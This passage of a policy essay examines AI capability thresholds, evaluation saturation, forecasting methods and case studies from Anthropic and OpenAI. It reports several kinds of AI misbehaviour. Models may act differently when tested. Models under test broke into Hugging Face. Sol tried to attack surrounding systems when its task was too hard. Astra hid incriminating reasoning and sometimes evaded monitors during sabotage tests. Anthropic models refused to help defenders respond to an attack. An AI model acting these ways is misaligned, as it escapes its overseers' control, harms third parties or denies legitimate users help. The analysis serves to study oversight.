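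Goemans and colleagues give several real cases. In recursive self-aggregation, a model repeatedly combines its own draft solutions into better ones. This technique let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, perform about as well as the highest setting of o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for its attacks.

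The base model still limits what a system built on it can do. Big Sleep used a model at or near the frontier, and no software would have got the same result from a much weaker one. Goemans and colleagues accept this and do not propose giving up tests of models. They argue that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level, even if the most that anyone can do still depends on the best models. That seems right, and it matters most for models with public weights. A company that finds its hosted model is more dangerous than it thought can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

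The researchers suggest asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do. Testers can come closer to answering this narrower question, since a lone amateur with $1,000 and a month has fewer options than a state. The researchers also recommend that developers watch public leaderboards and forums for new techniques and retest released models when one appears, so an evaluation result would hold only until then. Developers could also try to predict how much later techniques will raise a model's ability, though Goemans and colleagues think safety decisions can't yet rely heavily on such forecasts.

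Models may also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

### Why an argument from inability expires

Developers often defend a release by arguing that the model is unable to cause a certain harm, whatever its aims or its user's. This argument from inability is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to trust the model's aims or the company's safeguards. For example, if a model can't plan and carry out a long sabotage campaign, it hardly matters whether it is inclined to.

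METR, the nonprofit that proposed the first threshold policies, has repeatedly found that limited capabilities are an important part of the case that Anthropic's models pose little risk. In an October 2025 review, METR agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly for this reason.

A year later, METR's researchers came to a similar view of much stronger models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had previously called this risk "very low". Its case for low risk was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the remaining harms.

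In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

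This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed during Anthropic's review. The low estimate of risk is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but the reason for it is much less reassuring, because it depends on limits to capability that developers are working hard to remove. Each new model weakens the argument that models are too limited to be dangerous, whereas a safeguard or a better training method might carry over to the next model. If those limits disappear before other protections improve, the same reviewers could reach a different verdict on the same safeguards.

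To show that a model is below a capability threshold, evaluators need tasks that it fails. Once the model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the test is saturated and no longer gives an upper limit on its ability. Evaluators then can't use that test to show that the model is below the threshold, even if it would still fail at the real task.

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. It could not find one, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment partly on earlier trends, limited information from Anthropic, and observed weaknesses, such as the model's poor choices about which measures of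 success to pursue.

When tests saturate, evaluators have to rely more on judgment and on what the developer tells them. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Most of its tests of autonomy were saturated, so the finding about the model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a criticism of the evidence, and the risk may well have been very low anyway.

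When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic had supplied, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. METR ran only a few tests itself. A developer's staff may know a model better than any outsider can after ten working days of access. But they also have an interest in releasing it, and outsiders can't easily check impressions that staff have formed by working with the model every day.

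Giving evaluators more information does not remove the ambiguity either. Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Low risk is compatible with having crossed the threshold, because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before the serious danger.

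### Acting when nobody can rule out a capability

Supporters of thresholds have a good reply to much of this. A developer can put its safeguards in place as soon as it can no longer rule out the capability, without waiting for an evaluation to prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic says that it has done this when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. Under such a rule, the developer treats an ambiguous result as crossing the threshold and needs strong evidence to avoid the safeguards.

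Simple arithmetic supports the rule when safeguards are cheap. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected loss if it is dangerous and lacks the safeguards, *r* the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose the loss would be $10 billion and the safeguards would prevent half of it. If they cost $50 million, they are worth having when the probability of danger is above 1%, so an ambiguous evaluation result is enough to justify them.

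Now suppose that the response is a long pause, which costs $2 billion and also prevents half the loss. The probability would have to be above 40%. "We cannot rule it out" is a poor argument for that, because people can say it of a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous as well as of one with a 60% chance. The more a response costs, the more evaluators need to know, and the expensive responses belong to the highest thresholds, where good tests are hardest to build. (The figures are invented, and real estimates of *p* and *L* would be very uncertain.)

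The rule also produces more false alarms. Suppose ten out of 100 models would help a novice make a weapon. If a company adds safeguards only after a laboratory trial shows clear help, it might cover four of the ten and one of the 90 harmless models. If it adds them whenever quick tests fail to rule out danger, it might cover all ten, along with 60 harmless models. The company would avoid six potentially disastrous misses, but six in every seven models with safeguards would not need them. Users of those 60 models would face blocked questions, slower service or identity checks for no benefit, and biologists and security researchers are likely to be affected most.

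A company would struggle to measure its real rate of false alarms. If it adds safeguards and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been harmless all along. The company could use later laboratory trials to find out which, and relax any safeguards that proved unnecessary. But the results may be as unclear as those of Hong and colleagues, and few people may still be using the model by then.

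As models improve, more of them will pass the quick tests. If every new frontier model does, a "cannot rule out" rule applies to all of them, and the evaluation no longer helps the developer decide which models need safeguards. The safeguard is then effectively permanent for frontier models, and the developer loses much of the saving that made a threshold attractive. That may be acceptable for misuse classifiers, which Anthropic says it could run at reasonable cost, but it is harder to accept for safeguards that would stop a company from releasing its models at all.

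Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one made for a weak case. A company can decide to protect its own model on a suspicion, but it will usually need firmer evidence to convince a competitor to do the same.

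## How far ahead can a crossing be forecast?

Some safeguards take months to build. Protecting a model's weights from a well-funded spy agency, for example, may mean replacing hardware, rewriting internal software and hiring specialists. If a company plans to add such safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out a capability, it has to start building them before the model reaches the threshold to avoid a long delay, so it needs to forecast when that will happen.

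Researchers have tried to forecast three things about AI models. Training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is the easiest to forecast. Benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of tasks, are harder. Most capability thresholds describe what people could do with a model outside a test, which is the hardest to forecast.

### Training loss

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In the second stage, which is largely reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as coding and receives a reward for good results. Pretraining loss, often reported as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In the usual units, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%, on a geometric average.

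Much of the early work on forecasting concerned pretraining loss. Goemans and colleagues cite several studies of "scaling laws", which found that performance in pretraining follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute improves it by roughly the same proportion. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

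A scaling law predicts the loss for a given method and amount of compute, but not when somebody will find a better method. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in a post for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast that extended the first line for another year would have predicted about a seventh of the improvement that the new pace brings.

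The break may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI measured the losses on a small set of held-out data, and the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Two indexes that combine many capability measures show no such break. METR's hypothesis for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

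Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave most of the question unanswered, because models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more useful.

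Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A company can't build a safeguard against a capability it can't identify. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so the same number would mean different things at the two companies.

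### Why training compute is a poor predictor

Compute has a great advantage for forecasting because a developer knows it before training begins. But *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Regulation under California's SB 53 started at that figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. McCandlish's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

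According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, so a regulatory trigger of 10^26 could miss capable models if used on its own. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead, the figure the EU already uses, and it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors'.

Lowering the compute trigger to 10^25 operations would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, just above the new trigger, and about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, far below it. To keep catching the same ability, legislators would have to keep lowering the trigger, and each time it would also cover more harmless models.

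Other inputs can also substitute for compute. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens when answering. A very large training run is still a good reason to test a model carefully, but a small run is only weak evidence that the model is below a capability threshold.

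### METR's time horizons

Ordinary benchmarks are hard to use for forecasting because models saturate them within a few years. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that nobody can predict much later models' scores on benchmarks that would challenge them, because those benchmarks don't exist yet. Forecasters therefore need a scale that covers both easy and hard tests.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to how long the task took a person. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks, for example, its horizon is about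 an hour. That hour is the time a person would take, and the model may take only minutes.

In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that the frontier horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

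If the older trend of doubling every seven months had continued from one hour in March 2025, the horizon would have been about seven hours by November 2026, a quarter of the 27 hours METR reported. The trend would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027, roughly 13 months later than models did. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, which may explain part of the difference, but the error is large for a forecast made less than two years ahead.

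The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace.

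Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw how quickly models made the first increase might have expected the second to be just as quick.

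METR has warned that models are getting harder to measure. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, but only to 31. As models solved more of the suite, the results came to depend more on how METR analyzed them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

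Checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to work that requires judgment. In the November study, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing a report in MIT Technology Review). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam's horizons, extrapolated from benchmarks, were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam didn't use METR's direct measurements for this comparison and messy office work is hard to score. But a gap anywhere near that size would make it very hard to predict from a horizon alone when AI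 will be able to automate a research laboratory.

### How forecasters have done

Few people have published forecasts of AI abilities that are precise enough to score. Those who have were sometimes too bold and sometimes too cautious.

In 2025, the bold forecasts overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR measured GPT-5, the leading model that month, at two hours and 17 minutes. The scenario *AI 2027* implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, at about the same time. The best score was about 75%, according to a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

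A few months later, the errors seemed to run the other way. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But by November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to her original median. She may have been roughly right about the year and wrong about how unevenly the progress would come. (The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its tasks.)

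Another forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when a doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to a tenfold increase a year.

Predictions about dangerous uses are even rarer. The best one to check against results comes from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Forecasters expected far more novices to succeed than actually did, and they wrongly expected the group with AI to do much better than the group without it. Forecasters who had followed the rapid rise in AI models' biology test scores could easily have made the same mistake.

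### When one skill jumps ahead

Forecasters can also be right about general progress and still miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first shared only with selected organizations. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

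An early internal version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 therefore appeared between two versions of the same model, and a developer that tested only the early one would have missed it. The jump was also harder to see because several benchmarks were nearly saturated. The difference between the two models became clear once researchers released harder benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

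Epoch AI could not say whether the model had made a similar leap in finding new flaws, because models already scored near the maximum on public benchmarks for that skill. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If researchers can't tell afterward whether a skill has jumped, they are unlikely to forecast the next jump.

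Automation of AI research raises a further problem because it could speed up progress toward every other threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for when AI makes capabilities progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. In a securities filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's investigation of the company as showing that it had already met it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but with a range from 1.3 to three times. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

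### How early the warning has to come

Suppose a developer evaluates its models every three months and needs nine months to build a safeguard. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after an evaluation. The developer learns of this three months later and finishes the safeguard nine months after that, so the warning level has to be one that models reach at least 12 months before they become dangerous.

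If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in 12 months. That factor is about 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months and about 10 if it is 3.6 months. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours. To give 12 months' warning, the warning level would have to be about 30 hours at the slower pace and 10 hours at the faster one.

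| What the developer allows for | Months of warning | Factor at a 7-month doubling | Factor at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months, safeguards already built | 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Evaluations every three months, nine months to build | 12 | 3.3 | 10 |
| The same, plus a model seven months ahead of trend | 19 | 6.6 | 39 |

Suppose a developer set its warning level at 30 hours because it expected a doubling time of seven months, but the real figure was 3.6 months. Models would go from 30 hours to 100 in a little over six months. Three of those months might pass before the developer's next evaluation, leaving it about three months to do nine months' work.

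It could protect itself with a larger margin, but this quickly becomes impractical, as the last row shows. To allow for a jump like Mythos Preview's, it would have to start work at a horizon of about 2.6 hours, only slightly above GPT-5's in August 2025. Such a warning would have covered every leading model for the past year. This estimate gives only a sense of scale, because it applies a figure from hacking benchmarks to time horizons.

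Developers that rely on METR's published time horizons need a still longer margin. METR may take some time to measure a new model, or may not measure it at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Shortening the work helps more than improving the forecast. With monthly evaluations, the 12 months become 10, and the factor at the faster pace falls from 10 to about seven. If the developer has already built and tested the safeguard and only has to switch it on, it needs a factor of less than two. But building safeguards early means paying for some that turn out to be unnecessary or have to be redesigned for a model nobody expected.

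### Which thresholds can be seen coming

Developers are most likely to anticipate the crossing of a threshold for a broad ability that many checkable tasks can measure, such as completing long software projects. Models have improved at these abilities fairly steadily, and forecasts have been off by about a year's progress or less. Such forecasts are accurate enough to justify starting work on a safeguard, but too imprecise to schedule its completion for the month before it is needed.

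Thresholds for a single skill, such as exploiting software flaws, are harder to anticipate. Trends in related benchmarks can show that the skill is improving, but one model, or even one late stage of its training, can bring several months' progress at once. A developer could still get some warning by testing more often during training, with tasks that current models clearly fail.

Other thresholds have little or no trend to extrapolate. Nobody has a long series of laboratory trials showing how much successive models help novices make a pathogen, and each new trial takes months. OpenAI's Critical thresholds include new kinds of attack and new biological threats, for which there may be no earlier examples to count. Forecasters can judge that such abilities are getting closer as models improve at the skills involved, but they can't predict the date reliably enough for a developer to put off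 building safeguards.

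## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

In four well-documented cases between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI had to decide how to handle a model at or near a worrying level of ability. Anthropic had written thresholds for biology and AI-assisted research, and OpenAI had them for hacking. Anthropic also held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but no threshold in its policy seems to have required that.

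### Anthropic's biology safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic activated the safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025. The deployment rules are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had no proof that its models could give such people serious help, but it treated the models as having crossed the threshold because it could no longer show that the risk was low.

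The most visible result was Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which the company says its policy pushed it to develop. Anthropic also says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at "reasonable costs". It first described ASL-3 in September 2023, which gave it about 20 months to prepare.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy, believes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without it. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products, while other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked questions and decided which customers to exempt. A public requirement helped get busy people in many departments to cooperate. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the security work focused on a few measures, such as caps on outgoing data, rather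 than on many small, less exciting improvements.

Staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it had to stop a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the model's weights, while others thought it required much less. Anthropic revised the policy on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

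In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. It raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". The gap may have affected only some uses of the models. But ASL-3 had been in force for about 15 months, so for most of that time Anthropic was wrong about how well its main threshold-triggered safeguard was working.

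### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. Yet the company's policy had no threshold for hacking. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that earlier versions only listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment". The version of February 24, 2026 no longer mentioned them. Anthropic gave no reason, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

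Anthropic does not appear to have added a hacking threshold later, although it revised the policy twice in April alone. The contents list of its August risk report sets out the changes since the previous report, and the only new thresholds are for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the dangers it assesses are loss of control, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. The restriction therefore looks like a decision the company made on its own judgment, about two months after it dropped cyber operations from the policy.

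In June, Anthropic released a safer version for general use. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class.

It is encouraging that Anthropic acted without a rule requiring it to. However, the company would not have broken a promise by releasing Mythos Preview to everyone on the first day. Outsiders also had no written standard for judging whether the June version was safe enough.

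### OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI had capability thresholds for hacking, and its models approached the highest one quickly. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level. It came to that conclusion on August 6 and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

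The company was already dealing with a serious incident from July, when other models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases its first model treated as High in cybersecurity |
| July | Models under test break into Hugging Face; OpenAI begins restricting its research systems |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra and pauses work on it that does not meet stricter security rules |
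| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities |

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, software that runs code inside web browsers. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best released model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on better-defended targets. According to OpenAI, Astra built an attack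 that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

This evidence was much clearer than what Anthropic had for biology, because testers can run an attack and see whether it works. OpenAI still had to judge whether the results met the Critical threshold, which requires success against "many" hardened systems.

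OpenAI was able to release the model two days after the designation because it had spent the previous 25 days strengthening safeguards, without knowing whether the model would turn out to be Critical.

It is harder to say how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as committing the company to a pause at Critical. In September, OpenAI tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, although in August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. The August 7 finding clearly led OpenAI to pause Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and to extend monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI might have done some of this anyway after the embarrassing break-in.

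OpenAI released Astra some weeks later than planned, a spokesperson said in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also described "great cost and delays to frontier research", on top of the computing power needed for monitoring. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, although OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

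Such safeguards can also hinder defenders. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the July attack, so the company turned to an open Chinese model. A safeguard that is too broad can push legitimate users to less protected models, which attackers can use too.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, of whether models would attack the surrounding systems when their assigned task was too hard, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Both results suggest improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, leaving classifiers and account monitoring to stop those.

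The monitoring has a weakness that matters for later models. It relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI relied more on monitoring because Astra crossed the threshold, even though the monitoring works less well on Astra.

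OpenAI had not updated its framework in time, so it also had to work out what it required of a Critical model while preparing to release one. OpenAI wanted to sell Astra, and within four weeks it decided both what would count as adequate protection and whether Astra had it.

A further weakness is that if a company reserves its best monitoring for its most dangerous models, a model that it underestimates gets less of it. The July break-in exposed this weakness at OpenAI, which had rated Sol, one of the models involved, as High, not Critical. Another, unreleased model had run without monitoring because OpenAI underestimated what it could do, its chief scientist Pachocki said in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

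### Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the definition of its threshold for AI-assisted research, along with what it promises to do there.

| Version | What counts as crossing | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026, lower level | A model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | A documented case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
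| Before February 2026, higher level | A model could dramatically speed up progress, such as by fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Stronger safeguards, never clearly defined, or a pause |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Work toward the safety goals it has published |
| November 2026 | A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company sees or expects AI to double the pace of progress | Work toward the safety goals it has published |

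Williams and Freund trace the first of these changes, which removed the lower level. The latest wording comes from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Under it, a doubling counts only if AI, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that, as of July 15, AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. Most of the researchers at both organizations who worked on the question still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

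METR's broader study of the company, published on November 5, left a similar doubt. Its central estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the increase, so if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. These numbers fit the threshold fairly well, but they are not enough to establish whether the true figure was above or below two.

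Anthropic then changed its position within days. On November 2, its filing for a public share sale still described the threshold as one it might soon meet. On November 9, Anthropic published a document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not believe the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the filing to declare the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", without claiming that any existing model had crossed it.

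Counting expectations makes sense because researchers can measure faster progress only after it has produced better models. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had not noticed one earlier acceleration until after it happened. By declaring the threshold met early, the company gave itself more time to prepare. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and forecasts were among the material Anthropic did not let METR publish. Anthropic also did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster they would make its research, or when.

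The declaration had modest immediate effects. Under the policy, Anthropic works toward goals such as recording all its critical AI development and using AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by people or models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had already met another goal, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, on October 6, almost three months early. The company said it was still evaluating what the declaration implied.

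杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic also said it had no plan to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. Later in November, Amodei (2026) described voluntary steps to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including delaying training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. The policy does not appear to have required that delay.

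### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

A year earlier, the same declaration could have had much larger consequences. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the company was supposed to pause if the safeguards were late. Version 3 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, removed that language.

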